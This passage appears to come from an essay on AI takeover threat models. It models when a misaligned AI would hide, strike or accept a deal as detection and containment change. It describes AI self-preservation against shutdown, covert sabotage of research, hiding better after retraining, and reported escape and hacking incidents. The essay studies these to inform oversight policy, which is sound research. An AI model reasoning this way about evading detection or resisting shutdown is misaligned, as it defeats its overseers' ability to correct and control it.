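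But every copy could also make a mistake. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance of doing something rash, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. More copies therefore make an early warning more likely, but they also make an attempt harder to contain if the others join in.

An AI's operators can inspect and retrain it, which is a large advantage that defenders don't have against human hackers. If developers caught one early attempt, they could replay it, as Anthropic did with its models' break-ins, and perhaps prevent the next. But retraining could also teach a model to hide better, as Google's small training run did.

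### The decision model without an exit

In the earlier decision model, a noticed intruder that faced fast containment did best by leaving. For an AI that gains nothing by leaving, we set k, the value of leaving, to zero. We keep the plan's value (V = 100), the share of the plan that is ready (r = 0.4) and a strike's chance of success (s = 0.1). As before, q is the chance that people stop the AI if it waits.

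| q | Strike | Wait | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | **10** | 0 |
| 0.98 | **4** | 2 | 0 |

The AI hides when q is 0.90 and strikes when q is 0.98, switching at 0.96, so better detection can lead a hidden AI to attack. A human intruder with k = 15 would leave in both cases.

Whether people are better off depends on how much harm a partial success would do. The AI has a 10% chance of completing its whole plan if it hides, and a 10% chance of carrying out 40% of the plan if it attacks. Better detection has made the attack smaller but no less likely to succeed. People have gained a great deal if that 40% amounts to a data centre outage, which they can repair, but they may have gained almost nothing if it includes releasing an engineered virus or putting copies of the AI on thousands of outside machines.

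Detection works better with containment. If defenders also cut s to 0.02, a strike is worth only 0.8. At q = 0.98, the AI then goes back to hiding and has a 2% chance of completing the plan.

An AI that stays hidden can still do harm. In the story that opens the Redwood Research proposal, a misaligned AI never attempts a takeover because it doesn't think an attempt is worth the risk of getting caught, but it quietly sabotages research that might expose it. Nobody learns that it is misaligned, and a more capable successor eventually takes over.

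*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a related choice. The AI earns a steady reward but risks a shutdown at every step, and it can accept a one-off loss of reward to confront people and end that risk. In an invented example, the AI could earn 1 unit of reward a day for 100 days. With a 10% daily risk of shutdown, it can expect to earn about 10 units in total, so it comes out ahead by confronting people if the one-off loss is less than about 90. With a 1% daily risk, it can expect about 63 units, and that threshold drops to about 37.

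A greater risk of shutdown thus makes confrontation more attractive, but the paper's model assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If confrontation worked only one time in 20, the AI with the 10% daily risk of shutdown would expect at most 5 from it, so it would do better to carry on as before.

### Offering the AI something better

People could also try to make stopping worthwhile for the AI, which would raise k in the model. If they promise it something worth 10 and it thinks there is a 50% chance they will deliver, accepting is worth 5. At q = 0.98, that is better than striking or waiting. At q = 0.90, waiting is worth 10, so the promise would have to be worth more than 20. Better detection therefore reduces how much people need to promise.

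Redwood Research proposes a deal with AIs that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The developer would donate money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging research and report the security flaws it knew about. Most of the money would probably stay invested until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept the deal.

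Stastny and his co-authors think the main difficulty is making the promise believable. An AI may know that people break promises, and that developers sometimes train models on invented facts. The AI also risks more by negotiating than the developers do, because it may reveal that it is misaligned before it has any assurance of payment.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* finds human credibility more tractable than that, but gives more weight to other obstacles. A deal's prospects depend on what each side gains and how far each trusts the other. These factors roughly multiply, so a single one near zero can ruin the deal. The human negotiators may lack the authority to promise what the AI wants, such as a share of humanity's future resources. A reader commented that governments would take an extremely grim view of individuals who negotiated with AIs they knew to be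 misaligned. Paying an AI in resources it can use freely could also help it attempt a takeover later.

The AI's promises are also hard to trust, because people can't immediately check whether it has given up on taking over. The taxonomy therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. Ransomware victims similarly can test a decryption key but can't check that criminals have deleted stolen data. By the same reasoning, developers should pay for evidence of misalignment before they pay for a promise of good behaviour.

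Salib and Goldstein would go further and give advanced AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that under current law, people and advanced AIs would each do best by disabling the other first. Many small trades might change this, since both sides would lose future gains if they fought. A promise never to shut an AI down wouldn't solve the problem, because people could not credibly commit to keeping it as AIs became more capable. Salib and Goldstein also accept that a contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

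Bargains are also fragile when one side is getting stronger. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people and AIs would expect the terms of any deal to change as AIs gained power, so neither could fully trust it. They might also disagree about who would win a fight, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. An AI that overestimates its chances may reject a reasonable offer and attack early.

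### Would people heed a failed attempt?

An AI's confession alone might persuade very few people. One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* said it wouldn't convince sceptics and suggested paying more for compelling evidence. A real attack would be harder to dismiss, but people could still ignore it or draw the wrong lesson.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI, lists the conditions for an effective warning in its post *Warning shots for AI existential risk*. The warning must come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people and make a strong impression. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and someone must have a policy ready. The post applies these tests to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks, and concludes that there may well never be a warning that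 leads to an adequate response. It leaves rogue AIs for future research.

A failed takeover attempt would probably surprise people. It might also be easy to attribute to AI, because the developer could have records of what the AI had done. But it might not make much of an impression. MIRI contrasts the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, with the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The pipeline attack never touched the control systems, but the company stopped pumping and Americans queued for petrol. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated and cut off power to about 230,000 people, but the outage lasted only a few hours and few people outside the security field remember it.

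If people pay attention because of visible disruption, an attempt that fails safely will be a weak warning. Staff might isolate the AI within minutes, and the public might hear months later that there had been a technical fault, or hear nothing. Even the staff might misunderstand what had happened, as staff at the smaller Polish heating plant did.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people have already ignored many warnings. AIs have lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the response has been "a collective shrug". Developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that COVID-19 didn't lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts still debate whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic. Because any early disaster would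 probably involve a fairly weak AI, companies might argue that the answer is to build a smarter one.

They wrote this in August 2025, before the break-ins of 2026. By the time of his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt was co-leading an investigation into how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That investigation is closer to how engineers respond to a plane crash, but still far from the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

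Preparation might make a future warning more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the US overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, partly because some officials had already wanted to. Researchers interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) have proposed a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. This could alert policymakers to attempts that do too little damage to make the news.

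### An AI that improves too fast

The argument is weakest when an AI improves faster than people can respond. Suppose its chance of a successful takeover is 1% today and will be 50% in a week. It gains by striking today only if it thinks people are more than 98% likely to stop it during that week. If its chance would instead rise from 1% to 2% over a year, it would gain by striking today if it thought the chance of being stopped that year was just over 50%. Defenders might be able to create a risk of just over 50% in a year, but they are unlikely to create one of more than 98% in a week.

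Offering the AI a deal also works badly here. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a developer whose controls work so well that it sees no need for a deal. Then a single jump in ability makes the AI too powerful to accept anything the developer can offer. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger AI would have as little reason to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants.

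Defences would have to improve as quickly as the AI. Carlsmith argues in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that protecting the world against superintelligent AIs will probably require superhuman intellectual work. People might have to get some of that work from AIs they don't trust, which he calls "extremely dicey".

Slowing the AI's improvement may therefore do more than watching it more closely. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that he would be much more optimistic if developers paused for an extended period around the point where AI can fully automate an AI company. Goldstein similarly suggests capping increases in capability. If a pause held the AI's chance of success at 1%, the AI would gain nothing by waiting, and even a small risk of discovery would make it better to strike immediately. But an AI that expected the pause to end could still wait.
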